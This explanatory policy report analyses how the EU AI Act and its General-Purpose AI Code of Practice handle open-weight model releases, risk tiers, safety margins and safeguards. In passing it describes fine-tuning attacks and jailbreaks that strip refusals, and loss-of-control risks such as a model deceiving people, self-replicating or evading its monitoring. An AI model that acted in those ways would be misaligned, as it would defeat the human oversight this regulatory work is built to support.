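# How the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice treats open-weight releases when deciding whether systemic risk is acceptable

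## The AI Act, the Code of Practice and open-weight models

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments that developers of large AI models can follow to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers only the most capable models. Developers that sign the chapter promise to decide, before release, whether a model's large-scale risks are acceptable, and to withhold the model if they are not. Some developers keep a model on their own servers and sell access to it. Others release the model itself for anyone to download and cannot recall it afterward. The Act and the Code apply to both kinds of release, but the promise is much harder to keep for a model that anyone can download.

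### Weights, fine-tuning and release

A model of this kind is mostly a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, often hundreds of billions of them. During training, a computer gives the model a stretch of text, measures how badly the model predicts what comes next, and adjusts each weight slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words. The resulting weights contain everything the model can do, as well as its tendency to refuse certain requests.

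Fine-tuning continues the same kind of training on a much smaller set of examples. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant and to teach it to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a nerve agent. Anyone else who has the weights can also use fine-tuning to remove those refusals, at a tiny fraction of the cost of the original training.

When a developer serves a model through an interface, such as a chat website or an API (a connection for other people's software), the weights stay on the developer's machines. The developer can screen requests, keep logs, suspend accounts, and quickly replace or withdraw the model. When a developer publishes the weights, users can run the model on their own hardware. This benefits researchers, who can study the model's internals, and companies, which can adapt the model and keep their data in-house. But the developer's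 filters no longer apply to what users send or receive, and deleting the file from a website does not remove the copies people already have.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, whatever the licence. "Open source" is a narrower term, and the AI Act attaches legal conditions to it that many open-weight models do not meet.

### The two tiers of general-purpose models

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has separate rules for AI systems, meaning finished products, and for the general-purpose models inside them. A general-purpose model shows "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of tasks. Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission looks at training compute instead, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025)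 set an indicative criterion of more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute, plus the ability to generate language or to make images or video from text. Training a model of one billion parameters on a lot of data takes roughly 10^23 FLOP. The criterion can misclassify models in both directions. For example, a speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose if transcribing is all it does well.

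The upper tier covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as risk that is specific to "high-impact capabilities", has a significant effect on the EU market through the model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and can spread at scale. High-impact capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Article 51(2) presumes that a model has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the indicative figure for the lower tier. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

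The rules for counting training compute matter particularly to open-weight developers. They must include the compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating any synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible. When they distil a smaller model from a larger "parent" model, training it to imitate the parent, they need not include the parent's compute. A distilled model can therefore gain much of the ability of a model far above the threshold while its own counted compute stays below it. It would then enter the upper tier only through its actual capabilities or a designation.

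Under Article 52(1), a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Developers plan their computing budgets before a large training run, so this duty can arise before training has finished, or even begun. In the notification, the provider gives the estimated compute to two significant figures and explains the estimation method.

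The provider can argue in the same notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The provider must prove this, and its duties continue while the European Commission considers the case. The Commission does not accept safeguards, existing or planned, as a reason to take a model out of the systemic-risk tier. Safeguards count later, as part of how the provider deals with the risk. This order seems right for open-weight models, because their safeguards may not last.

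### What Article 55(1) demands, and of whom

Every provider of a model in the upper tier has four duties under Article 55(1), which the European Commission's *General FAQ* restates in plain words:

- to evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
- to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
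- to track, document and report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay;
- to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises these providers. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Commission also counts serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's weights, as serious incidents.

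The four duties apply regardless of how the provider releases the model, and they last for its whole lifecycle. The European Commission interprets the lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run and continuing while the model is on the market and in use. For an open-weight model, the lifecycle has no obvious end, because people can keep using their copies for as long as they like.

The original provider also remains responsible in nearly all cases where someone else modifies the model. A downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the modifier of a model with systemic risk cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third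 of 10^25 FLOP. Removing a model's refusals takes far less compute than that. The Commission justifies the high threshold by saying that an original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications change the systemic risk. This suggests that providers can foresee smaller modifications and should plan for them, though the Commission does not say so in the guidelines.

### The open-source exemption and where it stops

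Articles 53(2) and 54(6) exempt providers of some open releases from part of the ordinary duties. These providers do not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, write documentation for companies that build on the model, or, if based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content, because publishing weights reveals little about either.

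To qualify, the provider must publish the weights together with information on the model's architecture and its use. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission treats these terms as disqualifying:

- a limit to non-commercial or research use;
- a ban on passing the model on;
- a demand for an extra licence once a user's product passes some number of monthly users;
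- a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

Licensors may require attribution and require others to share derivatives on the same terms. They may also restrict uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and non-discriminatory. They may check who is downloading the model, as long as the check does not unfairly exclude people, for instance by country of origin.

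A provider also loses the exemption if it charges for commercial use while academics use the model free, if users must buy support to get the model to work, or if the model is available only on a hosting site with paid access or paid advertising. A provider can offer optional paid services alongside a free model and keep the exemption.

The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, and its purpose explains why. Legislators gave two grounds for it in recital 102: open models help research and innovation, and publishing weights, architecture and usage information already provides a high level of transparency. The second ground justifies sparing providers some transparency paperwork, but not the work of finding out whether a model could help to cause a catastrophe. The exemption never covered the duties in Article 55(1). For a model with systemic risk, therefore, the choice between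 a permissive and a restrictive licence does not change the provider's duties under the Act.

### When an upload counts as placing on the market

The duties apply to providers that place a model on the EU market. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the current definitions. Placing on the market means "the first making available" of a model on the EU market, and making available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, for payment or free of charge. A free download can therefore count. The phrase "commercial activity" may exclude a purely academic release, though few academics have the compute to train a model with 10^25 FLOP.

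The European Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include its first upload to a public catalogue, hub or repository for direct download on the EU market. The provider is the developer that uploads the model, not the site that hosts it. This applies wherever the developer is based.

If a developer outside the EU releases a model there and another company builds it into a product for European customers, the developer is normally still the model's provider. But if the developer has excluded distribution and use on the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way", the company that brought the model in becomes the provider instead. It is uncertain how well this exclusion works for published weights, because the Commission does not say whether a licence clause is enough when Europeans can still download the file.

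### Dates, and what the 2026 omnibus changed

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026, and providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before 2 August 2025. Because the Commission treats everything a provider builds on one large pre-training run as the same model, the later deadline appears to cover new fine-tuned versions of an old model.

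Under its enforcement powers, the Commission can request information, evaluate a model itself, and request measures up to and including recalling the model from the market. Fines can reach 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The powers took effect on schedule, as Stan (2026) reported the next day in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

In between, the EU amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "AI omnibus", which entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but changed very little for general-purpose models, although many people thought the EU had delayed the whole Act. The regulation amends no article between 50 and 56, so the tiers, the threshold, the duty to notify, the open-source exemption and the four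 duties of Article 55(1) are unchanged. Its recitals on timing deal with high-risk systems and the marking of AI-generated content. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) also reported that enforcement of the model rules would begin as planned.

The one direct change removes the Commission's power, under the old Article 56(6), to approve a code of practice by implementing act and so give it general validity across the EU. Legislators reasoned that codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption that a signatory complies with the law. The Commission must still assess whether a code is adequate and publish its assessment.

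The omnibus also makes a small concession to open releases in its ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. If users get around a system's safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given its "release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)". That wording applies only to finished systems under this prohibition, and Article 55 has no equivalent.

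### The Code's three chapters and the people who wrote them

A provider could read "assess and mitigate" in Article 55(1) in many ways, so the Code adds detail. Independent experts submitted it to the Commission on 10 July 2025, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Signing is voluntary, and providers that don't sign can show compliance by other adequate means.

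*Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, summarises the Code's three chapters. Under the Transparency chapter, signatories fill in a standard form on each model's design, data, energy use and licence, and keep it for ten years. As under the Act, free and open-source models are exempt from this chapter unless they carry systemic risk. The Copyright chapter covers lawful web crawling, respect for rights holders who opt out, and complaints. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories write a standing Framework for managing systemic risk, identify and analyse each model's risks, decide whether those risks are acceptable, add safeguards if they are not, and send the AI Office a Model Report before release.

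The Commission appointed chairs and vice-chairs from industry, academia and policymaking to lead the drafting of this third chapter. They worked through several drafts over nine months, with comments from providers, civil society and independent experts. In a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they wrote it assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. They argue that systemic risk is by definition specific to the most advanced capabilities, and that the 10^25 FLOP threshold may soon no longer identify only the most advanced models. They cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed the threshold within a few years. They ask the Commission to raise or supplement it, to give providers a quick way to contest the presumption, and to state that it will enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier.

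### Open-weight models above the threshold

The chairs' examples of covered models were OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which are closed. But open-weight models can exceed the threshold too. The clearest case on published figures is Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta released in July 2024. Meta's technical report of that month, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, puts the training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold. A common rule of thumb, which multiplies six by the number of parameters (405 billion) and the number of training tokens, or word fragments (about 15.6 trillion), gives about the same figure.

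Meta released that model before August 2025, so it has until August 2027 to comply. Meta might also contest the classification, since a model from 2024 looks old by the European Commission's standard. The Commission judges whether a model is among the "most advanced" by comparing it with the frontier at the time of notification, not with a fixed level of capability.

Other strong open-weight models fall below the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in December 2024, uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The same rule of thumb gives roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold, for a model that competed with Llama 3.1 405B on many benchmarks. Both examples are from 2024 and training runs have grown since, so more open-weight models have probably crossed the threshold. Still, compute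 is a rough way to sort models, because a developer that trains efficiently can publish the weights of a very capable one without triggering the presumption. The Commission would then have to show that the model belongs in the upper tier.

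## How the Code decides whether a systemic risk is acceptable

Once a model is in the upper tier, its provider has to assess and mitigate systemic risk, but the AI Act gives no method for deciding how much risk may remain. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* provides a procedure for this. Measure 1.2 divides it into four steps:

1. The provider identifies the systemic risks that stem from the model (Commitment 2).
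2. It analyses each of them (Commitment 3).
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable (Measure 4.1).
4. If they are not, it adds safeguards or security measures and goes back to the first step (Measure 4.2).

Signatories must complete this process before placing a model on the market. They repeat it when something seriously undermines their earlier conclusion, and in most cases every six months for their most capable models. In between, they run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, such as reaching a certain amount of training compute. The procedure is the same whether the provider sells access to the model or publishes its weights, but that choice can change the result of nearly every step.

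The provider must set out in advance, in its Framework, how it will decide whether a systemic risk is acceptable. Under Measure 1.1, it must finalise the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model and at least two weeks before release. Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on the Code during drafting, considers this a real improvement. In *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he points out that companies must now decide beforehand which capabilities would be unacceptable, whereas they could previously use their discretion around the time of release.

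### Identifying and analysing the risks

Measure 2.1 gives two ways for a risk to get on the list. For the first, the provider lists the risks its model could pose within five broad types, which match the kinds of harm in the Act's definition of systemic risk. It then keeps the risks that meet that definition. The examples in Appendix 1.1 include major accidents, discrimination, concentration of power and non-consensual intimate images.

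The second way involves no judgement. Appendix 1.4 names four specified systemic risks, which every signatory must analyse for every model:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. The model could make it much easier for malicious people to develop, acquire or use such weapons, or make the resulting attacks much worse.
- Loss of control. People could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model, for instance because it deceives them or replicates itself.
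- Cyber offence. The model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
- Harmful manipulation. The model could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

This list came out of a drafting dispute over whether to concentrate on extreme risks or give equal weight to others, such as risks to fundamental rights. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) calls the list a compromise and notes that its four categories mostly reflect traditional AI safety concerns and barely mention fundamental rights. A provider may still have to address a risk to fundamental rights, but only if it first concludes that the risk is systemic.

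Appendix 1.3 lists "release and distribution strategies" and "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" among the possible sources of systemic risk. A provider that plans an open-weight release should therefore already count the release itself as a possible source of risk at this stage.

For each risk on the list, the provider writes scenarios of how it might come about (Measure 2.2). It then gathers background information such as incident data and expert opinion, tests the model, traces the pathways from the model's abilities to harm, and estimates how likely and severe that harm would be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified example of such a pathway. A moderately resourced criminal group uses AI to harvest email addresses, write malware and compose convincing phishing messages, and then holds small companies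 to ransom. Because AI reduces the expertise and time each step needs, attacks become more frequent and succeed more often. The paper's criticisms of current practice are of particular interest because Marta Ziosi was a vice-chair of the group that drafted this part of the Code.

Measure 3.4 lets providers express the risk estimate in almost any form, such as a single word ("moderate" or "critical"), a pair of labels ("unlikely" and "high impact"), or ranges of percentages and euros. Two providers could therefore analyse the same risk carefully and produce results that cannot be compared directly.

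Signatories are still working out parts of the method. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, a Commission taskforce of signatories discussed two of these parts at its third meeting. They were how to forecast when models will reach higher levels of capability, possibly by combining several companies' estimates, and how to define realistic manipulation scenarios to test models against.

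### What Measure 4.1 requires

Measure 4.1 covers the decision itself. The provider must describe and justify in its Framework how it will determine whether the risks are acceptable, and to do so it must:

1. define, for each identified systemic risk, appropriate risk tiers that
   - are "defined in terms of model capabilities", though they may also take in the model's propensities (what it tends to do), risk estimates or other suitable metrics,
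   - are measurable, and
   - include at least one tier that the model has not reached;
2. describe how it will use the tiers to determine whether each risk, and the overall systemic risk, is acceptable;
3. justify how using the tiers in this way ensures that each risk, and the overall systemic risk, is acceptable.

If tiers do not suit a risk, the provider may define other appropriate criteria, except for the four specified risks, which always need tiers. Finally, the provider applies its criteria to each risk, with a safety margin, using at least what it learned in the first two steps.

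A model can reach a tier and still be acceptable. Measure 1.1 requires the Framework to describe the safeguards and security measures the provider would need once a model reaches each tier. So a provider can conclude that a very capable model is safe to release because its safeguards are good enough. For an open-weight model, this argument depends on safeguards that keep working after other people have the weights.

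Ziosi and colleagues found that at some companies, reaching a threshold leads to an outcome such as "do not release", as in Meta's 2025 framework, while Anthropic and OpenAI apply stricter safeguards at each successive threshold. Measure 4.1 permits both approaches. The first seems more natural for a company that publishes weights, since many of the safeguards typically used in the second only work on the company's own servers.

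Capabilities are a convenient basis for tiers because a provider can test them before release, but they are only a proxy for risk. Ziosi and colleagues object that capability thresholds often neglect outside factors, such as who wants to do harm and what they would need. The mode of release is another such factor. A model gets the same score on a test of hacking skill whether its weights are secret or public, so a tier based only on that score treats both releases alike. The decision can then account for the difference only through the safeguards and the safety margin.

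Making a tier measurable takes judgement too. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) selects 19 public benchmarks for a public dashboard of evidence on the four specified risks. The legal categories are broad and each benchmark measures something narrow, so the paper links each benchmark to specific harms and then links those harms to the risks. A provider has to make similar links when it decides which test results will count as reaching a tier.

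Because the provider must define a tier it has not yet reached, it has to plan for its next, more capable model. Measure 1.1 also requires the provider to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has already reached.

Measure 4.1 also covers "the overall systemic risk", for which there is little established practice. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' frameworks mostly judge risks one at a time and often include no method for combining them. In some other industries, a large reduction in one risk can make up for an increase in another. The Code's wording appears to exclude this, because each risk must be acceptable individually and the overall risk must be acceptable too.

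### A risk tier in practice

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives worked examples of risk tiers. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, wrote this template mainly to match the Code. Its tier for cyber offence covers a model that could carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own, at no more than the cost of hiring human experts. Under METR's test, a model reaches this tier if, after elicitation, it can solve with 50% reliability hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours.

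Before developing such a model, the company in the template must protect the weights well enough to stop most malicious attackers from stealing them. Before releasing it, the company must:

- check the identity of anyone who wants to use the advanced hacking abilities;
- monitor for criminal use and ban the users responsible;
- make its best effort to train the model to refuse harmful requests, and filter what goes in and out.

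Only the refusal training would remain in a downloaded model. A provider that adopted this tier as written could not meet the conditions for publishing the weights of a model that reached the tier.

One tier in METR's template covers models whose guidance significantly raises the chance that non-experts could successfully develop, acquire or use a chemical or biological weapon that kills more than a hundred people. The template's hypothetical developer commits not to release such models with open weights. METR stresses that the Code does not prescribe any of the template's tiers and that the listed safeguards may turn out to be insufficient.

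*Path to Astra*, published by OpenAI in September 2026, reports that the company's Astra model is the first to meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, a model at this level can find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. Because "Critical" was the top level of OpenAI's scale, Measure 4.1 would require OpenAI to define a higher tier for cyber offence.

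### The safety margin

Engineers build a bridge to carry more than the heaviest expected load, because their calculations and materials may be imperfect. The safety margin in Measure 4.1 has the same purpose. It must be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and take into account the limitations of three things, as well as possible changes and uncertainties in them:

- The sources of the risk. For example, the model's capabilities may improve after the assessment, as people find better tools and methods for using it.
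- The assessment. The testers may not have brought out everything the model can do, and similar assessments may have been wrong in the past.
- The safeguards. The Code's examples are safeguards "being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted".

An invented example shows how the first two could work with METR's cyber tier, which begins at eight-hour tasks. Suppose a model manages five-hour tasks in testing. The provider expects better tools to increase that task length by half over the coming year, and its past tests have underestimated models by about a quarter. The adjusted figure is about 9.4 hours (5 × 1.5 × 1.25), so the provider should treat the model as having reached the tier. The Code contains no such formula, and a provider could justify a smaller margin or a different method.

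The third item matters most for open-weight models. Users circumvent a safeguard when they find a wording that the model fails to refuse. They deactivate it when they switch off a filter or fine-tune the refusals away. A model could also subvert a safeguard, for instance by evading the system that monitors it. Outsiders can usually only try to circumvent safeguards while the weights are on the provider's servers, but anyone with modest skills can try to deactivate them once the weights are public. So if a provider considers a model acceptable only because it refuses dangerous requests, the margin has to allow for copies that no longer refuse. Without good evidence that the refusals will survive, the provider has to judge the model almost as if it had no safeguards.

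Ziosi and colleagues report that developers often apply their thresholds without a margin, and so fail to account for weak tests, failing safeguards or unexpected changes. Signatories that leave out the margin depart from the Code, whatever form their thresholds take.

### Proceeding or not proceeding

Under Measure 4.2, signatories may proceed with developing a model, making it available on the market or using it only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. The rule therefore applies during training too, so a provider may have to pause development before the model is finished.

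If the risks are not acceptable, or the provider can reasonably foresee that they soon won't be, it must take appropriate measures before going on. In particular, it must:

1. keep the model off the market, restrict its availability (for example through licences or usage restrictions), withdraw it or recall it, as necessary;
2. add safeguards or security measures;
3. go through identification, analysis and the acceptance determination again.

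The first item gives providers a choice of responses, and a company that runs its own model can use any of them at any time. A company that plans to publish the weights has its main opportunity to act on Measure 4.2 before the upload, when it can still keep the weights private or offer the model only through an API. The duty to look ahead also matters more for open-weight releases, because a provider that foresees a problem in six months cannot plan to withdraw the model then.

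### What the provider must write down

The provider explains its decision in the Model Report. Measure 7.2 asks for:

1. a detailed justification of why the systemic risks are acceptable, including details of the safety margins;
2. the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
3. a description of how the provider decided to proceed, including whether outsiders such as governments or independent evaluators influenced the decision.

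The second item is unusual and useful because it makes the provider name, before release, the events that would prove it wrong. A provider that relies on its model's lack of virology knowledge might name the discovery of a cheap way to add that knowledge. If one of the listed conditions comes true, Measure 7.6 requires the provider to update the report based on a new full assessment. The AI Office therefore gets a list of things to watch for from the people who know the model best.

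Measure 7.3 requires the provider to supply the supporting evidence, including all relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The provider must also compare the model's risks with safeguards in place to those of the fully elicited model. For an open-weight model, this comparison shows how much of the case for release depends on the safeguards.

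The Code does not specify how detailed a "detailed justification" must be. In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, companies write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a specific use. A Model Report could take this form, but the methods for writing safety cases for AI are immature. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a safety case cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety.

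### Why acceptance is not a licence

When a systemic risk is judged "acceptable" under the Code, no regulator has set a limit for it or approved the model. The 10^25 FLOP threshold in the Act only helps to decide which models the duties cover, and the Code gives no number for how much risk those models may pose.

Older industries have numerical risk thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues cite the US rule that aircraft failures preventing safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. The regulator sets the figure in American aviation, but under the Code each provider sets its own criteria and need not express them as probabilities.

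The AI Office does not approve models before release either. Under Measure 7.7, signatories give it the Model Report by the time they place the model on the market, and there is no waiting period. If the Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it promptly sends an interim version with the justification that Measure 7.2 requires. The Office could therefore receive the reasons for releasing an open-weight model on the same day the weights become public.

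Providers have limited freedom to set their own criteria. The Framework must be "state-of-the-art", and the tiers and the margin must be "appropriate", a term the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. The AI Office can argue that an absurdly high tier fails this test. The Code also states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so the Office can find that a provider breached Article 55(1) even if the provider applied its own criteria faithfully.

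### Do providers mark their own work?

Many critics think this leaves too much to the companies. Papadatos broadly favours the Code but lists companies' discretion over risk levels among its gaps. He wants regulators to work toward explicit limits, as in aviation, though he concedes that such limits are hard to define for every risk while AI risk management is so young.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the AI Office enforces definitions it has little power over. In one of her examples, OpenAI's model Astra sometimes refused dangerous tasks during testing, so it was unclear whether it could have done them. OpenAI counted refusals as successes so that it would overestimate the model's abilities rather than miss one. Martino Lena finds this defensible, but notes that nothing required OpenAI to present it as a choice. She proposes that the Office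 keep a public list of the points where such judgements arise, so that providers have to explain their position on each.

The criteria can also change as models approach them. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its framework after Astra came close to the critical cyber threshold. The revision does not necessarily loosen the rules, and it came with new monitoring that had a compute overhead of about 20%. Still, it shows that a company can edit the standard it has to meet. Measure 1.3 allows such updates and requires a changelog explaining how and why the Framework changed. Measure 1.4 gives the AI Office access to the unredacted new version within five business days of its confirmation.

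Defenders of the Code can point to two outside checks, the first of which is external evaluation. Under Appendix 3.5, independent evaluators must test the model in addition to the provider's own staff. They may not depend on the provider financially or be under its control. The requirement does not apply to similarly safe or safer models, or when a provider searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. Providers that find nobody qualified must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on what qualifications and independence to expect.

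The second check is the Office, which sees the Model Report with only the redactions that national security law requires. It can compare providers' reports and notice when one provider is much more lenient than the rest.

External evaluation answers only part of the objection. Evaluators can catch a provider that underestimates its model, but the Code does not ask them to judge whether the provider set its tiers in the right place. Only the AI Office has the authority to contest that, and it will find providers hard to compare. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026 by the research organisation GovAI, found that providers' biological evaluations differ in methods, baselines and reporting formats. GovAI recommends a standard format and a fixed link between each capability threshold and a named response. The Office's capacity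 is also limited, and the Future of Life Institute has backed a call to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff.

Official guidance on words like "appropriate" would help both providers and the Office, and the European Commission has begun to publish some. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), released on 28 October, interprets Commitment 8, which concerns who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. It analyses each Measure's wording, context and purpose, compares the Measures with best practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with recommendations and a checklist. No equivalent appears to exist yet for Commitments 3 to 5, which cover risk analysis, acceptance and safeguards.

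## What the Code requires of safeguards that can be fine-tuned away

There is no official guidance on Commitment 5, so a provider that wants to publish a model's weights has to work out from the Code how much its safeguards count. The Code has no separate Measure for open-weight models. The main rule is in Measure 5.1, and its effect on open releases depends on a glossary entry, three appendices and the required contents of the Model Report.

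### The standard in Measure 5.1

Measure 5.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires safeguards to be appropriate, including "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". A fine-tuning attack changes the model's weights so that it no longer refuses requests, while jailbreaking uses a prompt to get past its refusals. Signatories must also take the model's release and distribution strategy into account.

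Commitment 5 requires safeguards to be robust enough to ensure that the systemic risks are acceptable. A safeguard is therefore robust enough if the risk stays acceptable while people are attacking it. Refusal training that is good enough for a model that would barely help a criminal could be far too weak for one that would help a lot.

Closed models can face both kinds of attack. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model through an API, which a customer could use to train the refusals away. But the company can screen the training examples, test the resulting version and delete it. People who have downloaded the weights can try as often as they like, in private, and keep the result.

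The phrase about release strategy could mean that safeguards must withstand whatever attacks the chosen form of release makes possible, so an open release needs tougher ones. It could also mean that the AI Office should expect less of a provider that publishes weights, because that provider has fewer tools available. The first reading fits the text better. Recital (c) does call for proportionality, but to the systemic risks, and recital (i) requires signatories to interpret every Measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating those risks. Expecting less of a provider because it has given up its tools would work against that aim.

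### Which versions count as the model

The Code often uses "model" to mean more than one set of weights. According to the glossary, a model can have many versions, including versions with different safeguards. In risk assessment and mitigation, the word generally covers all the versions that together make up the systemic risk, including the most advanced versions, their counterparts with "limited or no safety and/or security mitigations", and the widely used versions.

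A typical version without safeguards is a "helpful-only" model, which developers make for testing by training it to follow instructions but not training it to refuse any. While a helpful-only model stays inside the company, the main dangers are theft and misuse by staff, which the Code's security commitment addresses. Once the weights of the ordinary version are public, outsiders can make something similar.

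A version made by an outsider probably counts, although the glossary does not specify this. The glossary defines "use" of a model as use by the signatory "or other actors", and under the Commission's guidelines the original provider normally stays responsible when someone else makes a small modification.

A sensible reading of the entry is that a version of a model adds to the systemic risk to the extent that people can get hold of it. A helpful-only model could add a great deal if it is on a download site, but adds little if it is locked in a data centre. The entry cannot mean that every model must be acceptable with no safeguards at all, because then filters and refusals would never count, even on a closed model, and Commitment 5 would be pointless.

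Appendix 1.3.3 supports this reading. It lists removable guardrails as a source of risk, along with the release strategy and the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors. Removable refusals therefore affect the safety margin both as a source of risk and as a safeguard that may fail. A provider need not count the same danger twice, but it has no good reason to leave it out.

### What testers have to try

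Appendix 3.2 requires testers to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation techniques, which can include fine-tuning, and to at least match what the misuse actors in the provider's own risk scenarios could do. Suppose a scenario involves a criminal group with one good programmer and some rented computers. The group can mostly just write prompts for a closed model, but it can retrain a model whose weights are public, so the testers need to retrain that model too.

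Attackers can also share fine-tuned models, so someone who can't fine-tune a model can download a copy that another person has modified. Testers of an open-weight release should therefore probably match the skill of the most capable person who is likely to post a modified version, even if the typical criminal is much less capable. The Code does not say this explicitly, but a scenario that ignored sharing would be unrealistic.

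Appendix 3.3 covers testing the safeguards and again mentions fine-tuning attacks. Testers must consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether people are getting around them or have done so before, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. The last requirement is demanding for open weights because people may keep a downloaded copy for years, and its safeguards will stay the same while attack methods improve.

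The more a provider relies on safeguards to determine that a model's systemic risk is acceptable, the more thoroughly it must test them. It can therefore justify an open release by showing that the risk would be acceptable even without safeguards, which requires thorough elicitation but relatively little safeguard testing. Alternatively, it can rely on the safeguards, but then it must make a serious attempt to break them.

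Measure 7.3 requires the Model Report to compare the safeguarded model with the fully elicited one, explain how the safeguards meet Measure 5.1, and describe their limitations. For full elicitation, testers may remove the model's refusals and also give it better tools, more computing time or extra training on the task. If the estimated risk is much lower for the safeguarded model, the AI Office can ask what will keep it lower after the provider publishes the weights.

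### Which safeguards survive publication

Measure 5.1 gives eight examples of safeguards. They fare very differently once anyone can download the weights:

| Example in Measure 5.1 | After the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Filtering and cleaning the training data | Survives at first, because the model never learned the material. Attackers can try to teach it the missing knowledge or supply it in documents. |
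| Monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs | Ends, except on services whose operators choose to run the filters. |
| Training the model to refuse or give unhelpful answers | Stays in the weights, but a fine-tuning attack can remove it. |
| Staging access, for example by delaying publication of the weights | Works until the upload and then ends. |
| Offering tools that help others reduce the risk | Survives, because the tools are separate from the model. |
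| Techniques that give high-assurance quantitative guarantees about behaviour | Survives only if the guarantee also covers modified weights. |
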